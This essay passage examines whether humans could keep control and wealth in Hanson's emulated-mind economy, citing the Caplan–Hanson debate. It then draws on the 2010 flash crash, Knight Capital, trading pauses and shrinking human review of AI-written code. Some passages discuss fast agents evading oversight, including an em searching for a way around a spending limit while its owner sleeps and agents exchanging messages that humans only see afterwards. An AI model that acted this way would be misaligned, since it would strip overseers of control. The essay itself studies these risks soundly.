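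Hanson's doubts therefore apply much more to scattered owners than to owners of large blocks of shares. Humans could pool their shares in a few funds and outvote any manager. But the funds would need fast ems to watch the firms and decide how to vote, so humans would have to trust those ems instead.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), a blog essay about economies run by artificial intelligence, argues that ownership usually gives investors little more than the power to prevent the worst abuses by managers. That power would still make Maria rich by protecting her dividends, but it would not put her in control.

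### Choosing obedient ems

Caplan had another reason for thinking that humans would stay in charge. Humans would choose whose brains to copy, and he expected them to choose humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In July 2016 Caplan set out the argument in five steps:

1. Most humans would not see ems as human, and neither would the law.
2. At first, humans would control which brains they copied and what circumstances the copies woke up in, so they could keep ems as slaves.
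3. Apart from morality and law, an employer's only selfish reason not to use slaves is that it doesn't know how much each one can do.
4. Employers could find this out by testing a few dozen copies under threat of death, and then punish any other copy that did less.
5. Ems bred for docility, like farm animals, would be unlikely to organise a rebellion, so human control would last.

Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, and on that assumption he thinks this would be a great outcome.

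Hanson denied that obedient slaves would win in a competitive market. Competition favours the most productive minds, and he said in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots. Hanson had challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged it 80% wrong. By Hanson's count, Caplan rejected 12 of 19 claims, six of them because he believed ems would have no real personality or preferences of their own.

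Hanson expected ems to be somewhat more submissive than workers today. On Overcoming Bias he pointed out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and that workers in rich countries now accept more explicit ranking than most foragers or farmers would have. These people were all still recognisably human. He also said that threats of pain seem to motivate only the most routine and physical work. Caplan objected that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit, and cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked quickly and well under fear of execution. His objection is fair, but one weapons programme is weak evidence about a whole economy.

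The first step of Caplan's argument is weak for a different reason. Hanson argued in *Caplan Debate Status* that because the first scans would destroy the brain, people would volunteer only if they saw ems as human and expected decent treatment. Without volunteers, somebody would have to kill people against their will to scan them.

Even if ems were as docile as Caplan expects, humans might not have control. A docile worker obeys whoever gives the orders, and in an em firm a fast manager would give nearly all of them. If the manager is docile too, it may run the business badly, since Hanson's evidence suggests that jobs requiring initiative go better with motives other than fear. If the manager is ambitious, Maria's workers will obey a boss who acts too fast for her to follow.

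Peter McCluskey raised a similar problem when commenting on Caplan's post. He compared ems whose human owner checks on them once a day to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, and doubted that slavery had usually worked well at such distances. He expected that a firm under much human control would be too static to compete with firms whose managers had more discretion. He also asked what would stop ems from starting their own company and growing rich before any human could react.

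Maria needs a manager that shares her goals much more than she needs a docile one. A reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* suggested that this kind of loyalty would solve the whole problem. Aristocrats would have kept their position through an industrial revolution if they had owned some fraction of the capital and the same fraction of industrialists and workers had been fully devoted to enriching them. The reader was writing about artificial intelligence, whose loyalty would depend on engineering. Ems copied from people would come with families, ambitions and opinions, so humans would have to find loyal people among those available for scanning and hope that their loyalty lasted.

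### How long humans would own most of the wealth

Caplan assumed that ems would own nothing, so humans would hold all the wealth however large the economy became. Hanson estimated that humans' share of income would slowly fall.

The 2024 essay on capital ownership suggests that human ownership could fall fast. Before the Industrial Revolution, European aristocrats dominated politics and owned most of the land, which was then the main form of capital. They were in the best position to finance factories and railways, yet within 100 to 200 years they had lost most of their power. The essay attributes this partly to new firms growing from small loans and reinvested profits, which often left the old rich no chance to invest. Landlords who knew what a field would yield also had little idea what a factory would earn, so they could not charge industrialists the full value of a site.

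Humans in the em economy would face both problems. An em manager would know much better than Maria what a new business was worth, and could start it with its own savings.

If owners lose the same fraction of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, their share shrinks geometrically. The essay uses a 1% loss per round as an example but doesn't specify how long a round lasts. If a round is one doubling of the economy, and Hanson's em era has 24 monthly doublings, then the era has 24 rounds and the economy grows almost 17 million-fold.

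| Lost to newcomers in each doubling | Humans' final share, if they began with everything | Growth in humans' total wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 17 million-fold |
| 1% | 79% | 13 million-fold |
| 10% | 8% | 1.3 million-fold |
| 50% | 0.000006% | none |

With a leak of 10%, humans become extremely rich but lose nearly all of their economic weight. The essay predicts this kind of result, but it also suggests that established owners today probably capture less than half of new value. If humans lost half in every doubling, they would end the era no richer than they started.

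A leak that large seems unlikely in Hanson's scenario. Ordinary ems earn little more than the cost of their hardware, so they could not save much. Most of what leaked would go to the fastest ems. *Fast Em Bosses*, a post on Hanson's blog, argues that these ems would tend to be richer because their time is worth more.

One reader of the essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, so its historical example supports the opposite conclusion. Another answered that this counts only the few families still recognised as noble today, whereas perhaps 1% of Europeans in the eighteenth century belonged to the landowning class. Both may be right, but even the families that stayed rich no longer govern Europe.

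### Status and votes

If owners cannot direct firms one by one, they might still control them through the law. That requires political influence, which humans would find hard to keep.

Because quick thinking helps in arguments, *Fast Em Bosses* expects faster ems to win them, hold the key management jobs and enjoy higher status as a result. Humans would have the opposite marks of status, since they would be slow, retired, far from the cities and the last to hear news. Hanson does think slowness might earn respect in one role: some slow minds might become known for taking the long view, and others might trust them to look after capital.

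Votes would not depend on debating skill, but ems would soon outnumber humans. Suppose there are eight billion humans and every em is a kilo-em. The table compares one vote per mind with votes weighted by speed.

| Number of kilo-ems | Humans' share at one vote each | Humans' share if speed counts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 99.9% | 50% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | 0.8% | 0.0008% |

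If votes are weighted by speed, humans lose their majority as soon as there is one kilo-em for every 1,000 people. With one vote each, humans would keep their majority for another ten months if the number of kilo-ems doubled every month along with the economy.

But one vote per mind would be easy to abuse, because very slow ems cost so little to run that a rich candidate could create crowds of them as supporters. Speed weighting prevents this, because a given amount of hardware then yields the same number of votes however many minds run on it. It also gives whoever pays for the hardware some influence over the votes. Human owners could use this influence by employing ems who shared their politics, though a secret ballot would make it hard to know how those ems voted.

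Maria has more reason to want a vote than most people do today, because she could no longer earn a living if she lost her property. In the discussion *Ideas Wanted Democracy in an Em World*, one participant suggests that humans might not need votes. He says that he has no power over Google and doesn't find this at all inconvenient, and he asks why government should be different. It is different for Maria because an em parliament could repeal the law that makes her house hers, which Google cannot do.

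### The risk of losing everything

Hanson thinks humans have a reasonable hope of keeping their property. Workers today could easily rob retired people, but they don't, because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on and because many workers have retired parents. Ems might leave human property alone for the same reasons if they used the same courts, banks and stock markets as humans and still had ties to them.

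Caplan's objection is that a small risk adds up when history moves this fast. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he wrote, the chance per human year would be around 40%. If *p* is the risk in each generation and *n* is the number of generations, then

chance of expropriation = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Caplan does not say how many generations he has in mind, but a result of about 40% requires 100. For kilo-ems, each generation would then last only ten years.

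| Length of an em generation | Generations in a calendar year | Chance of expropriation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 39% |
| 25 years | 40 | 18% |
| 100 years (a full em career) | 10 | 5% |

Over a two-year era, the chance is about 33% if generations last 25 years and 63% if they last ten. If typical ems ran at only ten times human speed, the 18% chance would build up over a century.

Hanson replied that Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could. He said "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". Caplan, unsatisfied, wrote that his own argument implied humans were likely to be wiped out within a year, and asked, "Is my argument wrong? If so, why?"

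Caplan overstated his own result, since a 40% chance is less than even and ems could take humans' property without killing anyone. His formula also assumes that each generation faces the same risk, regardless of what happened in earlier generations. That is a poor assumption if the main uncertainty is what kind of society ems would build. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their institutions are sound and will never expropriate humans, and a 10% chance that they are unsound, with a 5% risk of expropriation in every generation. The risk in the first generation is still 0.5%, as Caplan supposed. But the chance of expropriation within 40 generations is 8.7%, and it can never exceed 10%, the chance that the institutions are unsound.

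On the other hand, the risk might grow as ems forget what human life was like. If it began at 0.1% and rose by 0.1 percentage points each generation, the cumulative risk after 40 generations would be 56%. Hanson discusses this possibility in replying to a review by Steve Fuller, who pointed to the way humans treat other primates. Hanson thinks people identify more with their ancestors than with their descendants. He says that when people imagine entering a Star Trek transporter, only half see the person who steps out as themselves, but when they imagine stepping out, nearly all see the person who entered as themselves. Ems might likewise feel closer to humans than humans do to ems. But he accepts that with enough change, ems could come to see humans more as humans see animals.

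Caplan also assumed that the danger grows with how much time ems experience. This seems right for shares and deeds, which ems could confiscate by changing a register, but less so for mines and farms, which they would have to seize physically.

History offers some evidence about how long property lasts. Participants in *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101* mentioned Benjamin Franklin, who left money in a trust in 1790 that paid out 200 years later, as he had arranged. Another participant knew of two similar bequests that came to nothing. He added that waqfs, the perpetual charities of the Islamic world, once owned a large part of several economies, but as far as he knew, none founded around the year 1000 still exists. A third asked what became of insurance policies in Russia after 1917 and pensions in Iran after 1979.

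If a fund has an even chance of lasting 200 years, its chance of lasting 1,000 is about 3%. This is much worse than Caplan's figure, but it applies to a single fund, which can fail through fraud or bad luck while most property in the country stays safe. Maria could protect herself against such failures by owning many assets in many places, but that wouldn't help if ems everywhere stopped honouring human claims.

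Ems would have less reason to seize human property if humans owned little. A participant in the same discussion argued that humans might be too small a part of the em economy to be worth robbing, even if each human was vastly richer than any ordinary em. Seizing everything humans owned would make ems about 1% richer if humans held 1% of all wealth, but ten times as rich if humans held 90%, as in Caplan's comparison. Wealth might put humans in charge, but it would also make them a target, and they would be safest after most of it had passed to ems.

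### The ascended economy

Humans might also keep their property in an economy that has stopped producing much for anyone. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who fears that competition will destroy art, love and other human values wherever they get in the way of profit. Alexander calls the end result the "ascended economy".

He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a customer wants to drive her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots because each change raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies instead of into family cars, and production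 grows faster than ever even though nobody wants what is produced.

Readers questioned this, and Alexander found a good reply himself. The first companies have to sell something to humans. Later companies supply those companies, and so on, so every chain of orders should lead back to something a human wants. A mining firm and a robot maker could lose this connection if they happened to buy only from each other, but no investor would set out to create such a loop.

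He saw another danger in long chains. If each company serves its customer's wishes slightly imperfectly, the errors compound. For example, if each passes on 99% of what its customer wants, only 37% of the original wish is left after 100 companies.

Ems make the scenario less bleak in one respect. They have wishes of their own, so an economy that served only ems would still pay for their music, friendships and retirement. Alexander worries that employers would adjust ems' minds to remove their interest in anything except work, for example with the equivalent of a permanent dose of stimulants. Hanson's evidence that productive people are not robot-like is less convincing here, because nobody has ever been able to adjust a worker's mind so precisely. His assumption that people will discover only a limited set of useful adjustments is a stronger reason to doubt this would happen, if it is true.

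Bill Woolsey, a reader of Caplan's second post, asked why humans would let such an economy grow if they were in charge of it. Hanson had answered a similar question from him under the original review, saying that the em economy would mostly produce what ems need to subsist, such as computers, energy and cooling. Woolsey could not see why owners would use nearly all the world's resources to house more and more ems.

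Each owner would have a good reason to reinvest in hardware. If investments double every month, Maria gains a great deal by putting her dividends into more hardware, and holding back would not noticeably change the total amount of it. Eight billion humans could each fully control their own savings and together produce a world that none of them had chosen. To prevent this, they would need a law limiting new hardware, and the table of votes suggests that they would have to pass it very early.

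## What people supervising faster machines have learned

No one has supervised an em, but people already supervise machines that work much faster than they do. Stock exchanges have rules that make trading programs wait, and software companies have to decide who checks code that AI systems write faster than anyone can read. In both cases people are responsible for work they can't follow as it happens, as Maria would be.

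### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then regained nearly all of the loss in the next fifteen. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, say that no news could explain the pattern.

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and stock markets. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report's description of trading in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the share prices of 500 large companies. One contract was then worth about $50,000. The time the selling program stopped comes from *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the same report in the trade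 publication FOW.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:28 | The program has sold about 35,000. Offers to buy have shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number that morning. Trading in the E-mini pauses |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies |
| 2:51 | The selling program stops |
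| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back at its earlier price |

The selling program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster whenever others traded more. At first, high-speed trading firms and other middlemen bought much of what it sold. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that the middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far fewer than the program had to sell, and that the high-speed firms traded in the same pattern during the fall as on the three days before.

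The exchange's software paused trading automatically because a chain of sales was about to push the price out of a fixed range, six index points in either direction. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. It then held an auction to set a single reopening price, as it does at the start of each trading day.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause let traders place the orders that led to the recovery. It has an interest in saying so, and nobody knows what the price would have done without the pause. However, the selling program kept running until 2:51, while the price was rising, so the main problem was probably a shortage of buyers, and the pause gave them time to come back. The pause lasted five seconds, barely enough for a person to read a price and click, so many of the buyers' orders probably came from programs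 too. A kilo-em would have experienced the 13 minutes before the pause as nine days, and the pause as 83 minutes.

The pause applied only to the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many were for ordinary customers, some of whom had left standing orders to sell if a price dropped. Exchanges later cancelled some of the trades. If Maria relied on a similar pause, it would also have to cover her firm's suppliers and customers, or the trouble could continue there.

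### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a trading firm in New Jersey, lost more than $460 million because of a mistake with its own software. According to the SEC (2013), the program that sent Knight's orders to market still contained an old, unused function, which Knight had broken in 2005 by moving a piece of code. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and when the market opened on 1 August, some customer orders set off the old function. The program no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over four million orders to market for 212 customer orders.

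That is about 1,500 orders a second, and the eventual loss was about $10 million per minute of the fault. According to Quimbee's legal summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, orders kept going out while Knight's technical staff looked for the cause. Finextra reports that the fault disrupted the prices of more than 140 stocks, and that a group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy before it merged with another firm.

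Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent 97 emails that mentioned the program and identified an error. Nobody acted on these warnings, partly because Knight had not set up the emails as alerts.

Knight's managers had the formal authority to stop every order, but this helped them little while they didn't know what was wrong. A fixed limit would have worked even if no one had found the fault. The SEC says Knight should have compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it, and linked its trading account to automatic limits on the firm's total risk. Knight's tool for monitoring risk could not stop orders.

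This is good evidence for having Maria's payment software enforce spending limits. An emailed warning has no effect until she reads it, and 45 minutes is a month for a kilo-em. But somebody has to think of the right limit first. The SEC complained that Knight's reviews mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked, when Knight should also have asked what might break.

### Making fast traders wait

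After the 2010 crash, American stock exchanges proposed a five-minute trading pause for any large company's shares whose price moved too sharply, according to the SEC's chairman. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, describe the scheme that replaced these pauses. It keeps trades within a moving price band and pauses trading if the price stays at its edge.

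Economists disagree about whether halting trading helps. A halt may only postpone a fall that is coming anyway. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it starts, which makes the fall steeper. Both effects are hard to measure because exchanges halt trading only when prices are already moving unusually, so ordinary days are a poor comparison.

Recent evidence on trading pauses is fairly favourable. Kasahara and Yamada's *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (2026) found that on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, prices moved less after a pause and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. During the pause, traders placed orders against the price movement, much as buyers may have done in Chicago in 2010. The benefit was largest for rarely traded shares. It was smaller for volatile shares that had recently lost value, especially when the whole market was falling, so pauses seem to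 help least when investors are most frightened. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* finds no need to change the American scheme's price bands, but this is the scheme's assessment of its own rules.

The right length for a halt depends on who needs time to think. An advisory committee thought that a five-second halt had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A five-minute halt would give a kilo-em three and a half days to study the market, while Maria could read two pages. The halt might therefore restore order among ems without giving her any say in what they did next.

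Trading halts happen only in emergencies, but an exchange could also make every trader wait routinely. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) proposed that exchanges hold an auction every second instead of trading continuously. In the later journal version, they suggested one every tenth of a second.

Under continuous trading, an exchange handles orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, so the faster trader wins every time, however small the lead. Suppose a trader is offering shares at $10.00 when news makes them worth $10.05. The trader tries to cancel the offer, but a rival whose computer is a ten-thousandth of a second faster buys the shares first and gains five cents on each.

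In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a tenth of a second, then makes all trades at the single price at which buyers want as many shares as sellers offer. The trader now has until the end of the interval to cancel an old offer, so the rival's lead matters only if the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second, which is one thousandth of the interval. If several rivals catch the offer, they have to outbid each other, so they compete on price rather than speed.

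Budish and colleagues supported their case with trading records timed to a thousandth of a second. Prices that normally move together over human timescales stopped doing so over very short ones, which gave the fastest traders frequent chances to profit from the difference. Budish and colleagues also argued in a letter to the CFTC that auctions would attract more standing offers and so make small crashes less likely. These are reasons to expect the auctions to work, but a trial in a real market would be stronger evidence.

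Batch auctions held every tenth of a second would help a kilo-em trading against a slightly faster em, since the kilo-em would have 100 subjective seconds to respond. Maria would need a much longer interval. If the exchange held one auction a day, she could read the accounts, sleep on them and make an offer in time, and she would pay the same price as everyone else. The kilo-ems could no longer respond before her, but they would have had 2.7 subjective years to work out what the shares were worth.

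### Reviewing code that machines write

The best recent evidence on checking fast work comes from software. A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can read and comment on. If the colleague approves it, someone merges it into the program.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief set engineers a target in June 2025 of doubling the pull requests they merged each month, using AI tools. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

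The company's total number of pull requests rose even more, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written reviewer comment from 39% to 21%. These figures imply roughly the following numbers for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

| | Before | April 2026 |
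|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

So people commented on about two thirds more code changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. AI reviewers took over much of the work, checking 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19% before the change.

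Human review also became slower. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to a decision, after adjusting for size, author and month. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of merged changes with human comments took at least 63 hours. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass human reviewers.

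This caused no obvious disaster. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. Much of the old human review may have been unnecessary, or AI reviewers may have caught most of what people would have caught.

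It is also possible that the faults have not shown up yet. The researchers had no data on customer complaints, security holes or how hard the code will be to change in five years. Counting pull requests also does not measure how useful they are. Because developers chose when to start using AI, the study cannot establish exactly how much of the increase AI caused. The researchers' cautious estimate for an individual developer's gain is 1.46 times. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit what its staff could spend on it.

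Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where the share of pull requests with detectable AI use had reached 17%. People reviewed about 80% of requests with no sign of AI, about the same share as before AI tools were common. The rate for AI-written requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after adjustment for differences between contributors. However, reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of code. Human review may therefore hold up quite well when machines write a sixth of the changes, but weaken when they write nearly all of them.

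Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, seem to review less. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of pull requests by AI agents in popular projects had no recorded review, though someone may have read them without leaving a comment. AI agents also wrote 72% of the review comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. People with little previous responsibility for a project got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than its core members did.

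Sometimes people see the work only after it is finished. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, recounts an August 2026 report from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR reported that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, which people studied afterwards.

### When checking is the scarce resource

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the whole economy could come to resemble that software company. Their conclusions are predictions from a theoretical model rather than measurements.

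The model compares the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of having a person check the result. Cheaper computing and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of machine work. The cost of checking falls much less, because it depends on how fast people can read, judge and learn from experience. The amount of work machines can do therefore grows faster than the amount people can afford to check, until human checking limits useful output.

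Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to skip checks rather than produce only what they can check. Suppose a human check costs $20, and one task in ten has a fault that costs the firm $100. Skipping the check saves the firm $20 and costs it $10 on average, so the firm skips it. If each fault also costs customers $300, the average total loss is $40 per task and the check is worth paying for, but the firm will still skip it unless it has to compensate the customers. Catalini and colleagues therefore want laws that make firms pay for such harm, and public investment in better ways of checking.

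They warn against relying on AI to check AI, because both may have the same blind spots. Maria would face the same problem with auditors copied from her manager. They also expect good human checkers to become rarer, because people learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, and fewer people gain that experience when machines take the junior jobs.

The software study fits part of this model, since human review became the bottleneck and the company turned to machines. The model also predicts that hidden faults will build up, but the study can't confirm or rule that out.

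In their model, Catalini and colleagues assume that the judgement needed for checking is tied to human time, but an em has human judgement and can use it 1,000 times as fast. An em economy could therefore have enough skilled checkers, but few of them would be human. In Hanson's scenario humans cannot earn a living by working, so few would have learned a trade well enough to question an em's report about it. Maria ran shops before the ems arrived, but her grandchildren might never have had a job.

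### How ems would differ

Knight's program could not notice that four million orders were far too many to fill 212 from customers, and the fund company's program could not ask whether its owner really wanted to sell at any price. An em has a human mind and would probably have stopped and asked in both cases, so accidents of this kind should be rarer in an em firm. But an em can also have plans of its own. It would know exactly when Maria was asleep, and it could spend subjective years looking for a way around a spending limit.

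The speed gap was also much narrower in scope. The trading programs placed orders quickly, but everyone who owned, repaired or regulated them worked at human speed. The regulators took from 6 May to 30 September 2010 to publish their findings, which were still useful because the markets had changed little. If kilo-ems had been running the markets, 400 years would have passed for them in that time, and the findings would have been long out of date.

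Finally, humans had written the rules before the crash. The Chicago exchange already had its five-second pause, and trading programs could not remove it. Kilo-ems could, if they ran the exchange. They might well keep some kind of pause, because they would use trading programs faster than themselves and would lose money in crashes too. But they would probably choose a length that suited them. If a kilo-em needs five seconds of its own time to respond, the pause would last five thousandths of a second, too short for Maria to notice.
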